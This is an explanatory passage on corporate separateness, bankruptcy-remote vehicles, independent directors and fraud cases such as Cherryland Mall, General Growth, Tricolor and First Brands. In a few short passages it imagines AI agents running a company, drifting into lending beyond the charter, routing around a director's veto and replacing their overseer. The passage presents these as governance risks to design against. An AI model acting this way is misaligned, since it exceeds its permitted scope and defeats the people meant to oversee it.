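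Property values fell in the financial crisis, and the company defaulted in 2009. In August 2010 Wells Fargo foreclosed and bought the mall with a bid of $6 million. The bank sued Schostak for the shortfall, which the parties later agreed was $2,142,697.86.

The guarantee made Schostak liable for the full debt if the company "fails to maintain its status as a single purpose entity" as the mortgage required. The mortgage did not define that status, but its section 9, headed "Single Purpose Entity/Separateness", included among the usual separateness covenants a promise that the company "is and will remain solvent". The company did not dispute that it was insolvent, so the bank argued that the company had lost its single purpose status and that Schostak owed the whole shortfall.

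The trial court agreed, and so did the Michigan Court of Appeals on December 27, 2011. As Butzel Long's *Court finds recourse liability against a guarantor due to borrower insolvency* (2012) explains, the judges reasoned that the mortgage used the phrase "single purpose entity" only in the heading, so it was natural to read everything in section 9, and nothing outside it, as the requirements for that status. Schostak's side objected that another clause stopped headings from defining or limiting the text. The judges replied that the heading merely showed readers where to look. They also found it irrelevant that the market had caused the insolvency, because the promise to remain solvent had no exception for market conditions.

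Most people in the industry seem to have understood the promise differently. In *Borman, LLC v. 18718 Borman, LLC*, a later federal case, Judge Cook (2015) wrote that many had intended such covenants as a promise not to file for bankruptcy or collude in someone else's filing against the company. If ordinary insolvency were enough to break the promise, a fall in property values would make the owner personally liable, and the loan would hardly be nonrecourse. The Michigan judges acknowledged that their reading "seems incongruent with the perceived nature of a nonrecourse debt" and that, if the industry's calculations were right, it could mean economic disaster for the state's businesses. But they thought the words were clear, and that it was not their job to rescue people from "bad bargains".

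The state legislature acted within about three months. At a committee hearing in February 2012, a mortgage banker testified that more than half of his firm's $2.8 billion of nonrecourse loans might count as insolvent. The Michigan Legislature's *Nonrecourse Mortgage Loan Act* (2012) took effect on March 29. It bars lenders from basing any claim against the borrower or guarantor of a nonrecourse loan on a promise to stay solvent or keep adequate capital after the loan is made. Lenders may still penalize an owner who voluntarily puts the company into bankruptcy. The act applies to existing loans, including those already in court unless all appeals were over.

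Schostak's appeal was still pending, so the state supreme court sent the case back to the Michigan Court of Appeals. In *Wells Fargo Bank, NA v Cherryland Mall Limited Partnership* (2013), that court reversed itself and held that the new law barred the bank's claim for the shortfall. Wells Fargo argued that the act violated the constitutional ban on state laws that impair contracts. The court answered that a state may override private contracts for a legitimate public purpose if its means are reasonable. The bank also suggested that David Schostak had benefited from political influence, since his brother Robert, a co-chief executive of the family firm, chaired the Michigan Republican Party. The judges found that the act would affect far more people than David Schostak, and noted that it had passed the House by 97 votes to 12 with bipartisan support. Legal News (2013) reported that Robert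 denied having pushed for the law.

The trial court still let Wells Fargo look for other grounds on which to recover. In November 2014 the Michigan Supreme Court halted those proceedings while the appeals court considered whether the trial court had gone too far (*Wells Fargo Bank Na v. Cherryland Mall Ltd Partnership*, 2014).

Meanwhile, others had noticed how valuable a solvency covenant could be. In the *Borman* case, investors who had not read the loan documents paid $756,000 in an online auction for a Detroit warehouse and the lender's rights under the old mortgage loan. They then sued the former owner and its guarantor for a shortfall of about $6 million, which the original lender had never tried to collect. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the Michigan act barred the claim.

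Ohio passed a matching law, effective in March 2013. Elsewhere the result depends on the court and the wording. According to Mondaq's *Springing Recourse for Breach of Solvency and Debt Payment Covenants*, the court in *Rich Albany* rejected a lender's claim under a similar covenant. But Weltman's *The Post-Closing Solvency Covenant as a Carveout in Nonrecourse Commercial Mortgage Loans* warns that courts in states without such a law could still follow the first Cherryland ruling. Borrowers' lawyers now negotiate the language. FBT Gibbons' *Cherryland Mall and the Limits of “Non-Recourse” Carveouts* gives examples of the newer wording, such as a statement that the borrower "intends to remain solvent" or a promise to pay its debts only if the property generates enough cash.

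The word "solvent" was precise enough that both sides agreed the Cherryland company was insolvent, but they disagreed about whether a market slump could breach the covenant. A bank with $2.1 million at stake enforced it. Compliance depended on the market as well as the company's behavior. A manager, human or AI, can obey a rule against mixing funds but can't keep shopping malls from losing value. Anyone writing limits for an AI-run company should probably attach the heaviest penalties to things its managers can control. Schostak was also lucky that thousands of loans used similar wording, so there was an industry to ask for a new law. The owner of an AI-run company with an unusual charter might have to accept a court's interpretation of it.

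### What separateness does not cover

A vehicle can follow every separateness covenant and still be badly run. A hotel company that spends $2 million on gold taps complies with the covenants if it pays a fair price from its own account and in its own name. The furniture company that turned into a lender could have made that change while keeping flawless books.

The covenants also do not make the vehicle obey other laws. A servicer that harasses borrowers may still deposit every instalment in the right account on time. The general promise to follow formalities covers the vehicle's own charter and corporate procedures, not consumer protection or fire safety.

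Separateness can even make things worse for outsiders. Suppose a fire at the $50 million hotel injures guests, who win $60 million in damages. The hotel has a $35 million mortgage and $20 million of insurance. Even if the building kept its full value, the guests could collect at most $35 million, made up of the insurance and the $15 million left after the mortgage. They might ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the company and holding its owner liable for the rest. Their case would be stronger if the owner had mixed its funds with the company's or if records were missing. Keeping the hotel company properly separate therefore protects the owner from the guests as well as the lender from the owner's creditors.

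The promise to keep adequate capital is the most likely to help people in the guests' position, because it could require the company to hold more money against such a claim. But the company makes this promise to the lender, who would judge it mainly by whether the loan was safe, and the guests usually could not enforce it. Since 2012, lenders on nonrecourse mortgages in Michigan have not been able to sue on it either.

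## Bankruptcy remoteness and the director who can say no

A hotel company can keep its own accounts, pay its own bills and still end up in bankruptcy, because the people who run it can choose to file, and US law doesn't require the company to be insolvent first. An owner whose other businesses are failing might therefore put a healthy hotel company into bankruptcy too, since the automatic stay would stop the hotel's lender from collecting while the owner reorganized the whole group.

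Courts will not enforce a promise from the hotel company never to file for bankruptcy. Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. Lubben explains in *Beyond True Sales* that Congress wanted creditors to bargain with a troubled business rather than break it up. If a borrower could sign that protection away, most lenders would probably ask it to, and the suppliers and employees who stood to lose would have had no say in the contract.

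### Three ways into bankruptcy

Schwarcz, in *Bankruptcy-Remote Structuring*, a law article from 2023, identifies three ways a vehicle can end up in bankruptcy, and designers have a defense against each:

| Route | Who starts it | What the designers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary filing | The vehicle's own managers | Require an independent director's consent |
| Involuntary filing | The vehicle's creditors | Keep creditors few and have them agree not to petition |
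| Substantive consolidation | Usually the sponsor's creditors | Impose separateness covenants |

Creditors who want to force a vehicle into bankruptcy must show that it is generally not paying its debts on time, or that a custodian has taken over its assets. A car-loan trust's noteholders and contractors usually agree not to petition until a year and a day after the trust has repaid its notes. Many practitioners think courts would enforce these agreements, but the American Bar Association committee found no case that directly addressed the question. The agreements bind only those who sign them, so hotel guests who had won damages from a vehicle for a fire, but had not been paid, could still petition.

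A voluntary filing has no financial test, so designers concentrate on who may authorize it. State law settles that question, and it generally lets a company's founding documents require more than an ordinary majority. A typical vehicle cannot file unless every director agrees, including at least one *independent director*. (In a limited liability company, this person is usually called an independent manager.)

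### Who counts as independent

The contracts define independence as a lack of ties. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *A Not-so-independent Independent Director in a Bankruptcy Remote Structure* quotes a typical definition, under which the director must not be, or have been in the previous five years, an owner, director, officer, employee or partner of the borrower or its affiliates. The director also must not be a customer or supplier that gets more than 10% of its purchases or revenues from them, control such a business, or be an immediate family member of anyone these rules exclude. A plumber who earns 4% of her income from the hotel could therefore serve, but the owner's brother could not.

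That definition covers only ties to the borrower. The contracts at General Growth Properties, the shopping-center owner, also excluded creditors and anyone who earned any revenue from the company. They made an exception for directors supplied by a "nationally-recognized company" in the business of supplying them, since a paid director would otherwise be disqualified.

Corporation Service Company, which also handles filings and other routine corporate paperwork, supplied General Growth with at least two managers, who served on the boards of more than 150 of the group's vehicles. The contracts allowed one person to serve on the boards of many affiliated vehicles, without setting a maximum. Someone with 150 boards and a 2,000-hour working year could give each board about 13 hours a year. That may be enough when nothing is happening, but it leaves little time to learn a company's business before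 voting on a bankruptcy filing.

### Kingston Square: an owner goes around the veto

Thirty-eight companies controlled by a property owner, Morton Ginsberg, borrowed about $277 million against apartment complexes in 1991 and 1993. The investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ) arranged the loans. The bylaws of the companies, or of the corporations that managed them, prohibited voluntary bankruptcy without the consent of all directors and shareholders. The independent director on each board was Laurence Richardson, a former DLJ vice president who had also worked as a consultant on the first loan. He earned $55,000 a year from serving on boards in DLJ's deals and called DLJ when his fees were late.

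The lenders began foreclosing in 1994. Ginsberg believed the apartments were worth more than the debt, but he assumed Richardson would block a bankruptcy and didn't ask him. Instead, another company Ginsberg controlled paid $75,000 to a law firm, which looked for creditors willing to file involuntary petitions against eleven of the companies. Only two trade suppliers joined, one that sold air conditioners and one that repaired elevators. The other petitioners were the companies' own lawyers and consultants. The first petitions arrived on September 16, 1996, the day before a scheduled foreclosure sale.

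The lenders asked the bankruptcy court to dismiss the cases as collusive. In *In re Kingston Square Ass'n*, Judge Brozman (1997) agreed that Ginsberg had orchestrated the petitions but refused to dismiss the cases. Circuit law required the lenders to show both that a reorganization would be futile and that the petitions were filed in bad faith. Ginsberg's role suggested bad faith but didn't prove it. No statute or court order barred these companies from bankruptcy, and he was apparently trying to save something for the unsecured creditors and outside investors. The bylaw restricted the companies' own actions but did not stop creditors from petitioning.

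Richardson's conduct also weakened the lenders' case. The boards had not met since the loans closed, and they met in December 1996 only after Brozman urged them to. The other two directors voted to ratify the petitions. Richardson abstained, which amounted to "a pocket veto" because the vote had to be unanimous. He said he needed more information, then took five weeks to send his questions. Brozman called this "a transparent stalling tactic" and concluded that he was independent "in name only". She ordered that a trustee be appointed to take over the companies, but did not decide whether the bylaw was valid.

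The case showed that suppliers could still petition against the vehicle and that the director was too close to the lender. Later practice narrows both gaps. The American Bar Association committee recommends that everyone who contracts with a vehicle waive the right to petition against it, which would cover the elevator repairer and the lawyers. The *Borman* judge noted that many lenders also want the borrower to promise not to collude in someone else's filing. Firms like CSC provide directors who have never worked for either side. But the next major case showed that a director with no ties to the lender may see no reason to protect it.

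### General Growth Properties: whom the director serves

General Growth owned or managed more than 200 shopping centers through about 750 subsidiaries and affiliates. The centers were making money, and their operating income rose by 4.5% in 2008. But their mortgages typically ran for three to seven years, with most of the principal due at the end, and by early 2009 the market for refinancing them had collapsed. In April, 388 of the group's companies filed for bankruptcy. Many were solvent vehicles whose own loans would not come due for at least a year. Lenders to about twenty of them asked the court to dismiss those companies' cases.

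Some of these vehicles could file only if two independent managers agreed. The group had replaced CSC's managers with two people experienced in restructuring. It told CSC in a letter dated April 16, the day of the main filing, that the change had taken effect on March 4. *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (Gropper, 2009) called the firing "admittedly surreptitious" but found nothing in the contracts to prevent it. The owner had the right to choose the managers, the new ones met the definition of independent, and the lenders conceded that the group had broken no rule. Two CSC managers who were still on other boards also voted to file.

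The American Bar Association committee describes the replacement directors as friendly to the parent. The boards did deliberate, holding seven meetings and three information sessions over about six weeks, and they left fourteen companies out of the filing. But the group's criteria for including a company were broad. A company could qualify because it had a loan due within three or four years or because it owned property that would help the wider reorganization.

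The lenders' main argument concerned the independent managers' duties. The contracts required these managers, to the extent the law permitted, to consider "only the interests of the Company, including its respective creditors", and gave them the duties of directors of a Delaware corporation. The Delaware Supreme Court had held in 2007 that directors of a solvent corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, even as it approaches insolvency. The lenders themselves insisted that the vehicles were solvent, which was why they thought the filings premature. The managers therefore had to consider the shareholder, the General Growth group.

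A lender's officer testified that he thought the independent manager's job was to prevent a bankruptcy filing. Gropper replied that lenders were "mistaken" if they thought a manager could serve solely to vote no on a secured creditor's behalf.

The lenders also wanted Judge Gropper to assess each vehicle's finances on its own. He refused because the lenders had known they were lending to part of a larger group, and the vehicles could repay the loans only by refinancing or with the parent's help. The parent companies could hardly reorganize billions of dollars of their own debt without knowing whether their subsidiaries would survive. He therefore allowed each vehicle's managers to consider the group's interests alongside the vehicle's, but not to sacrifice the vehicle's creditors for the benefit of the parent's creditors.

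The lenders lost less than they had feared. The court let surplus cash from the shopping centers go to the parent, but ordered that the mortgage lenders keep receiving interest at the normal rate and get new claims on other property. Gropper also stressed that his decision did not justify pooling the vehicles' assets with the parent's. Ramos Muñoz (2015), in *Bankruptcy-remote transactions and bankruptcy law*, distinguishes between shielding a vehicle from its sponsor's bankruptcy and keeping it out of bankruptcy altogether. General Growth's vehicles remained mostly shielded from the parent's bankruptcy, although they were in bankruptcy themselves.

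Lawyers rewrote their standard documents after the ruling. The owner can now typically remove an independent manager only for cause, such as bad faith, gross negligence or fraud, and must notify the manager before the removal takes effect. Under the new terms, the manager may still consider the owner's financial stake in the vehicle, but not the owner's other interests or those of the wider group.

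Suppose a bankruptcy filing would save the hotel's parent $5 million but cost the hotel company $1 million. Under General Growth's contracts, the manager could weigh the parent's gain against the hotel's loss. Under the new wording, the manager could consider only the $1 million loss and should vote no. Delaware lets limited liability companies alter their managers' duties this way but generally doesn't let corporations do so, which is another reason to choose a limited liability company.

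Rating agencies and many investors also began to require professional directors who understand that their role is not to block a bankruptcy, and that they should vote for one if it would be best for the vehicle. Yet Schwarcz still described independent directors in 2023 as people whose interests "would be allied with investors". Lenders may value the director partly because they expect a vote against bankruptcy, but a court would be less likely to enforce the arrangement if their documents said so.

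### Blocking shares

Some creditors prefer to hold the veto themselves. They take a *blocking share*, often called a golden share, and the company then needs their consent to file for bankruptcy.

Intervention Energy Holdings had defaulted on notes held by an investment fund, EIG. On December 28, 2015, EIG agreed to hold off on enforcing its rights. The same day, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2016), the company amended its operating agreement so that every member had to approve a bankruptcy filing, and sold EIG one unit of ownership for $1.00. There were 22,000,001 units in all, according to Mondaq. The company filed for bankruptcy in May 2016 without EIG's consent, and EIG asked the court to dismiss the case.

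Carey (2016) held in *In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC* that EIG's veto was "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the company's right to seek bankruptcy protection, and so void under federal public policy. It mattered that EIG was primarily a creditor. The law firm Skadden (2017) also emphasizes that EIG owed the company no fiduciary duty, meaning it had no legal obligation to put the company's interests ahead of its own. An Illinois judge had reached a similar result earlier in 2016 in *Lake Michigan Beach*, where a secured creditor had the right to appoint a director who could block a filing.

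Two years later, the Fifth Circuit's *Franchise Servs. of N. Am., Inc. v. U.S. Tr* (2018) upheld a veto. VanHofwegen's *In Re Franchise Services of North America, Inc* summarizes the deal. A car-rental company needed money to buy a competitor, and a subsidiary of the investment bank Macquarie bought all of the company's preferred stock for $15 million. The stock was convertible into 49.76% of the company. In return, the company amended its charter so that it could not file for bankruptcy without the shareholders' consent. It later filed without asking the subsidiary, and the bankruptcy court dismissed the case.

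Macquarie also said the company owed it money, but its subsidiary's investment was five times that claim. The Fifth Circuit saw "no compelling federal law rationale" for taking away a genuine shareholder's vote merely because it was also a creditor. The judges found that the subsidiary did not control the company and so owed it no fiduciary duty. They added that the company's remedy for a breach of such a duty would have been to sue the subsidiary, not to have a court ignore its vote. The court declined to rule on golden shares like EIG's (Cody and Douglas 2018, *Fifth Circuit Rules That Corporate Charter Provision Requiring Shareholder Consent for Bankruptcy*).

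The law is unsettled on who can hold a veto over bankruptcy. The earlier decisions might suggest that a real investor can and a lender cannot, but in 2020 a Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce a genuine shareholder's veto in *Pace Industries*. She held that on the facts of that case the veto itself created a fiduciary duty, and that the shareholder had offered no workable alternative to bankruptcy. In 2021 the same judge considered a case about the office tower at 245 Park Avenue in New York, where the investor SL Green had a say over bankruptcy. She found SL Green's stake "more akin to debt than equity" because it earned a fixed return and no share of the profits. Both are trial-court rulings that other courts need not follow.

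Drafters who still want a blocking share now have reason to give it to an investor with a substantial stake and a real share of the profits. The American Bar Association committee advises securitization lawyers not to rely on a blocking share. Adding one to a vehicle that already has an independent manager would help little and might make a judge suspicious of the whole structure.

### LTV Steel and the price of remoteness

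A director's veto does not help if a court treats the vehicle's assets as the sponsor's. An Ohio judge did this after the steelmaker LTV filed for bankruptcy in late 2000, when he issued an interim order that let the company use cash formally belonging to its vehicles. Lubben argues that such conflicts are hard to avoid, because securitization keeps assets away from a failing company while chapter 11 is supposed to help it survive.

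*Asset-Backed Securities* (Ayotte and Gaon 2005) used the ruling to estimate what investors pay for bankruptcy remoteness. It compared securities from two kinds of issuer in the six months before and six months after the ruling. Finance companies and other non-banks can file under chapter 11, so a judge might treat their vehicles as the Ohio judge had treated LTV's. Insured banks cannot file under chapter 11; if one fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes over, and its rules already prohibited this treatment of securitized assets. The ruling should therefore have worried investors in the non-banks' securities much more than investors in the banks'.

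Ayotte and Gaon measured each security's spread, the interest it paid above a benchmark rate of the same maturity. After the ruling, spreads rose by about 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) more on the non-banks' securities than on the banks'. The difference was statistically significant and remained when they controlled for other variables. An increase of that size on the car lender's $90 million of notes would be $225,000 a year.

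This is probably less than the full value of remoteness, since LTV made investors doubt the protection but didn't remove it. The estimate also assumes that nothing else made non-banks look riskier than banks in those months. The US economy was slowing, which could have hurt finance companies more than banks, although the controls should have captured some of that. Lubben cites industry estimates that securitization can be up to 150 basis points cheaper than a secured loan, but that figure includes other savings, such as not monitoring the borrower.

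Ayotte and Gaon also modeled when bankruptcy remoteness is worth having. In their model, remoteness works best for assets that a failing company can replace, such as customers' unpaid bills. If the company loses those, it can still reorganize by raising cash elsewhere, and new lenders will provide the cash only if the business looks worth saving. But if a vehicle holds something the company cannot operate without, such as a unique factory or a key patent, the vehicle's investors can demand a high price for it and may force a good business to close. Ayotte and Gaon include inventory, which LTV's vehicles held, among the assets a company may be unable to replace in time.

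### Who else pays

Schwarcz considers whether remoteness is good for people outside the deal. He argues that, besides making borrowing cheaper, it can help finance new ventures, because investors can back one project without taking on the risks of a whole company. It can also protect essential services. Regulators require many utilities to be separated from their parent companies in much the same way, so that a power company can keep operating if its parent fails, which directly benefits its customers even though they aren't investors.

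But remoteness can also shift risk from the parties to the public. Some people blame securitization for triggering the 2007–08 financial crisis, which hurt many people who had never bought a mortgage security. Schwarcz therefore rejects a simple efficiency test, which a practice passes if its winners gain enough to compensate its losers, even if they never do. He would weigh the practice's public benefits against its social costs and reform it to reduce those costs, partly by having lenders monitor and disclose more.

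Kingston Square is a smaller example. Thousands of people lived in its apartments, some of which had fallen into disrepair during the foreclosures. Brozman complained that neither the owner nor the lenders had acknowledged the residents' existence. Richardson's veto might have protected the lenders' collateral, but nobody had given him a duty to the tenants.

### A gatekeeper with one veto

An independent director can block one decision. That power depends on who can appoint and remove the director, to whom the director owes duties, and which rights a company cannot legally give up.

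An AI-run company could use the same device for other decisions. Suppose the garden-furniture company's charter had required an independent director to consent to any new line of business. The AI agents should not be able to choose or replace the director, or they could do what General Growth did. The charter would also have to state whose interests the director should consider. If it named only the shareholders, the director might well approve the move into consumer lending because it was profitable. Public policy would probably be less of an obstacle than for bankruptcy, since a company has no comparable protected right to start making loans.

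The harder problem is making sure the director is asked. A bankruptcy begins with a petition on a particular day, and a judge can dismiss it if the right people did not consent. But the furniture company drifted into lending through hundreds of small decisions, none of which obviously needed a vote. Its agents might also find a permitted route to the same result, as Ginsberg did, perhaps by having another company make the loans and pay a commission. A director who spends 13 hours a year on the company and relies on its agents for information would probably miss both the drift and the workaround.

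## Who checks the limits, when, and what they miss

A special purpose vehicle has no staff, and its independent director votes on only a few rare decisions, so lawyers, accountants, trustees, rating agencies and lenders do the routine checking. Most of them read documents, many of which the sponsor prepared. In September 2025 two large borrowers, the car lender Tricolor and the auto-parts maker First Brands, went bankrupt. Prosecutors later charged executives of both with pledging the same collateral to more than one lender.

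### Before the notes go on sale

If the car lender's $100 million of loans average $20,000 each, the pool contains 5,000 loans.

The lender's lawyers write the true-sale and non-consolidation opinions. The sponsor pays for them, though the investors who receive them may be able to sue if the lawyers were careless. The opinions are narrow in scope. Nelson Mullins' *First Brands After Conversion* (2026) points out that a true-sale opinion is no evidence that an asset exists, that the seller owns it, or that an earlier lender has released its claim. Texas law treats the parties' own label of "sale" as conclusive for unpaid customer bills, unless there is fraud or intentional misrepresentation.

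The rating agency reads the charter and contracts. According to S&P Global Ratings, lawyers generally don't give opinions on whether a vehicle is insolvency-remote, so the agency must judge that itself. It often takes comfort from the lawyers' letter on whether the transfer of assets is a true sale. That letter rests partly on managers' certificates, so the certificates, the letter and the rating may all depend on one person's word.

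Accountants take a sample of loans, say 150, and check that the borrower's name, the interest rate and the car in each loan file match the sponsor's spreadsheet. They carry out only the agreed steps, report any mismatches, and give no opinion on the whole pool. Suppose the car lender has already pledged 500 of the 5,000 loans to another bank. A random sample of 150 would contain about 15 of them, but the accountants would report no problem, because each has a real borrower, a real car and a file that matches the spreadsheet.

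The investment bank that sells the notes has more reason to check carefully. In a public offering, investors can hold it liable for a false prospectus unless it can show that it investigated reasonably. Its legal risk is usually smaller in private offerings to large investors.

Each of these checks happens once, and nearly all are checks of documents. A contract that forbids a second pledge would pass even if the sponsor never meant to obey it.

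### Once the cash is moving

After closing, more people look at what the vehicle and its servicer actually do, though often through the servicer's own reports. The usual arrangements are roughly these:

| Checker | When | What they examine | Who pays them | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Closing | Contracts and managers' certificates | Sponsor | A negligence suit |
| Accountants | Closing, often yearly after that | Sample files, then servicing procedures | Sponsor or servicer | Liability for doing the agreed work badly |
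| Rating agency | Closing, then until repayment | Contracts, past losses, servicer's reports | Sponsor | Reputation, occasionally a lawsuit |
| Servicer's officers | Monthly and yearly | Their own firm's work | Servicer | Prosecution if they knowingly lie |
| Trustee | Monthly | Reports and payments, against the contract | Vehicle | Liability for breaching its written duties |
| Bank's field examiners | Perhaps once or twice a year | Books, files, sometimes bank records | Usually the borrower | The bank's own money |

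The field examiners mostly work for *warehouse lenders*, banks that finance car loans until the sponsor has enough to securitize. Between visits, these banks rely on a *borrowing base certificate*, in which the borrower states how much eligible collateral it has and therefore how much it may borrow.

A monthly report can match the money the trustee receives and still be false. Suppose the car borrowers pay $2.7 million one month, but the servicer reports $2.5 million and keeps the difference. The trustee receives $2.5 million, as reported, and pays it out in the right order. To catch the theft, somebody would have to compare the report with the borrowers' payments, which is much easier if borrowers pay into an account the servicer doesn't control.

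Once a year, an officer of the servicer typically certifies that the firm has met its obligations. The certificate adds little information, but it makes a later denial harder and a deliberate lie riskier for the officer. Any penalty may come years later, however. In September 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued two executives for misleading investors about the subprime car loans behind a $100 million offering. It did not obtain final judgment until December 2025, according to the SEC's *James R. Collins and Robert F. DiMeo* (2025).

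Many publicly registered deals in the US also have a separate reviewer who can test loans against the promises the sponsor made about them. The review starts only if late payments pass a set level and investors vote for it. A servicer that hides late payments can therefore prevent the review.

### The trustee's narrow job

Before a default, a trustee acts more like a clerk than a guardian of the investors' interests. The Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which governs most publicly sold notes of this kind, lets the contract limit a trustee's liability before default to the duties the contract specifically lists. The trustee must check that the certificates it receives have the required form and content, but unless it acts in bad faith, it may assume they are true. Private deals usually have similar terms.

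After a default, the trustee must use its powers as a prudent person would in managing their own affairs. But fraud can keep this stricter duty from taking effect. If the servicer marks loans that borrowers have stopped repaying as current, the reports show no default. Contracts also commonly treat the trustee as unaware of a default until one of its officers actually learns of it or someone sends written notice.

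The trustee's fee is in line with its limited duties. The trustee in the example earns $8,000 a month, or about $19 a year for each of the 5,000 loans. That might cover moving the cash and filing the reports, but it would not cover phoning borrowers to confirm that they exist. Investors could pay for a trustee that checks more by accepting less interest, but they have mostly chosen not to.

### Ratings that the issuer pays for

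Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s issuers have mostly paid for them, partly because a rating is hard to keep from people who haven't bought it. A sponsor can ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous, so an agency that wants a $15 million cushion may lose the job to one that accepts $10 million.

SEC staff who examined the three largest rating agencies in 2008 found that they had not verified the loan data behind the securities they rated during the mortgage boom. In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities the company had rated triple-A in 2006. A Senate subcommittee reported the same year that more than 90% of the triple-A ratings on subprime mortgage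 securities from 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk.

The conflict of interest from issuers paying for ratings can't fully explain why the ratings on mortgage securities failed, because companies also pay for the ratings on their ordinary bonds, and those held up much better. Mortgage securities were newer and more complicated, a few banks brought most of the business, and the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. The conflict probably did the most damage where an agency's judgment was hardest to compare with other evidence.

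The commission also described a check that found the problem but had little effect. A firm hired by investment banks reviewed about 911,000 mortgages between January 2006 and June 2007 and concluded that 28% of them failed the lenders' standards with no good reason for an exception. The banks accepted 39% of those mortgages anyway. Investors generally did not see the results.

S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the federal government and a group of states over its ratings from those years. Congress has made rating agencies easier to sue, but issuers still pay them.

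### Tricolor: the same loans on two lists

Tricolor sold used cars, lent buyers the money to pay for them, and financed the loans with bank credit lines and securitizations. In December 2025 prosecutors charged its founder, Daniel Chu, and its chief operating officer, David Goodgame, with a fraud that they say began around 2018. They allege that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion (*CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). They also allege that Tricolor pledged some loans to several lenders at once, and that staff altered data on nearly worthless loans to make them look eligible.

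The SEC filed a civil case over the securitizations on August 18, 2026. Its complaint, which it summarizes in *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026), alleges that Tricolor raised more than $1.9 billion from noteholders while falsely telling them that no other lender had a claim on the loans. The vehicles still owed more than $945 million of principal when Tricolor went bankrupt. According to Hogan Lovells' *Colorblind?*, investors allege in a separate suit that some of the loans were to fictitious borrowers for fictitious cars, and that Tricolor falsified records to mislead auditors.

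Three of the four executives have pleaded guilty: Jerome Kollar, the finance chief, and Ameryn Seibold, a finance executive, in December 2025, and Goodgame in June 2026 (*Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*, Law360). Chu pleaded not guilty, and a judge set his trial for October 19, 2026 (*Tricolor Founder Daniel Chu Gets October Trial on Fraud Charges*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In August the judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge against him. Chu's lawyer calls the SEC's case a "rehash" of earlier allegations and says many of them are inaccurate (*SEC Sues Former Executives of Collapsed Auto Lender Tricolor*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The pleas leave little doubt that there was a fraud, but they don't prove every allegation about Chu.

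The purpose clause did not help here, because a vehicle that bought car loans from Tricolor was doing what its charter allowed, even if another lender already had a claim on those loans. A lawyer, trustee or accountant who had only one pool's files would not necessarily have noticed the problem, since the second pledge was on another party's list.

Comparing the lenders' lists of collateral should have exposed the loans that Tricolor had pledged to more than one lender. Every car has a unique identification number, so a computer could have matched thousands of loans across lenders in seconds, provided that Tricolor had not altered the numbers. But each lender normally saw only its own collateral, and nobody was responsible for combining the lists. Finding loans that Tricolor had falsely reported as current required a different test, comparing the reported payments with the cash that borrowers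 had actually paid.

Lenders began asking about discrepancies in the summer of 2025. Prosecutors say that in a secretly recorded call that August, Chu proposed blaming some of them on made-up policies for postponing payments. He worried about what would happen if the lenders sent an auditor who said "pull this up on your screen", and Kollar agreed that this "would be bad". If this account is right, Tricolor's managers could tolerate seven years of reports and certificates but feared an outsider looking at the live system.

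In their suit, the investors accuse Tricolor's banks and underwriters of ignoring warning signs. Whether or not they did, a bank in this business can have mixed incentives. It loses money if its credit line isn't repaid, but a new securitization can pay down the line with the noteholders' money, so a bank with growing doubts might prefer to see that deal close.

### First Brands: who collected the cash

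First Brands made wipers, filters and brakes, and reported about $5 billion in annual sales. When it filed for bankruptcy on September 28, 2025, it had $12 million in its corporate bank accounts and more than $9 billion in liabilities. Court papers described about $6.1 billion of ordinary debt, $2.3 billion borrowed through special purpose vehicles and $2.3 billion from *factoring*, the sale of customers' unpaid invoices for cash. Nelson Mullins warns against adding these figures because nobody had reconciled them.

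The vehicles borrowed against inventories of car parts. On October 30, 2025, their lenders accused First Brands of "widespread fraud", including false borrowing base certificates, and asked the court to take the vehicles out of the bankruptcy (*First Brands Lenders Allege 'Widespread Fraud' in Court Filing*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). Evolution Credit Partners, which also had agreements with the vehicles, claimed that First Brands had "fraudulently siphoned assets away" from them (*First Brands Lenders Allege 'Widespread Fraud' in Filing*, Transport Topics).

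In January 2026 prosecutors charged First Brands' founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward. They allege that James personally owned several companies that borrowed to buy First Brands inventory, which First Brands had already pledged to its main lenders. He allegedly routed the borrowed money through other entities to make it look like customer payments (*First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The prosecutors stress that these companies were only "nominally separate" and had no independent operations. An honest car-loan trust has no independent operations either, but its investors know it exists and its trustee is outside the sponsor's control.

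A former First Brands employee, Peter Brumbergs, has pleaded guilty.

The James brothers pleaded not guilty and initially faced a July 2026 trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026). In April their lawyers were pressing for a delay, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Former First Brands executives push for delay in criminal trial*.

Martin De Luca, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, gives the best account of why nobody noticed. His interim report of April 2026 found evidence of "widespread fraud" against the firms that bought invoices. According to Global Trade Review's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*, First Brands typed its invoice data into spreadsheets and uploaded them to a financing platform, and the American funders typically did not see the invoices. First Brands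 also collected the customers' payments itself and passed money on, so it could repay one batch of invoices with cash from selling the next, and the funder would see a payment arrive on time.

The missing check was to ask the customers. A retailer could have confirmed by email whether it owed $400,000 for brake pads. If retailers had paid the funders directly, a fake invoice would have produced no payment. Investors in a fund run by Leucadia Asset Management say they received documents promising this kind of control over the cash, and they allege that Leucadia never had it with First Brands. Leucadia's parent, Jefferies, denies any fraud.

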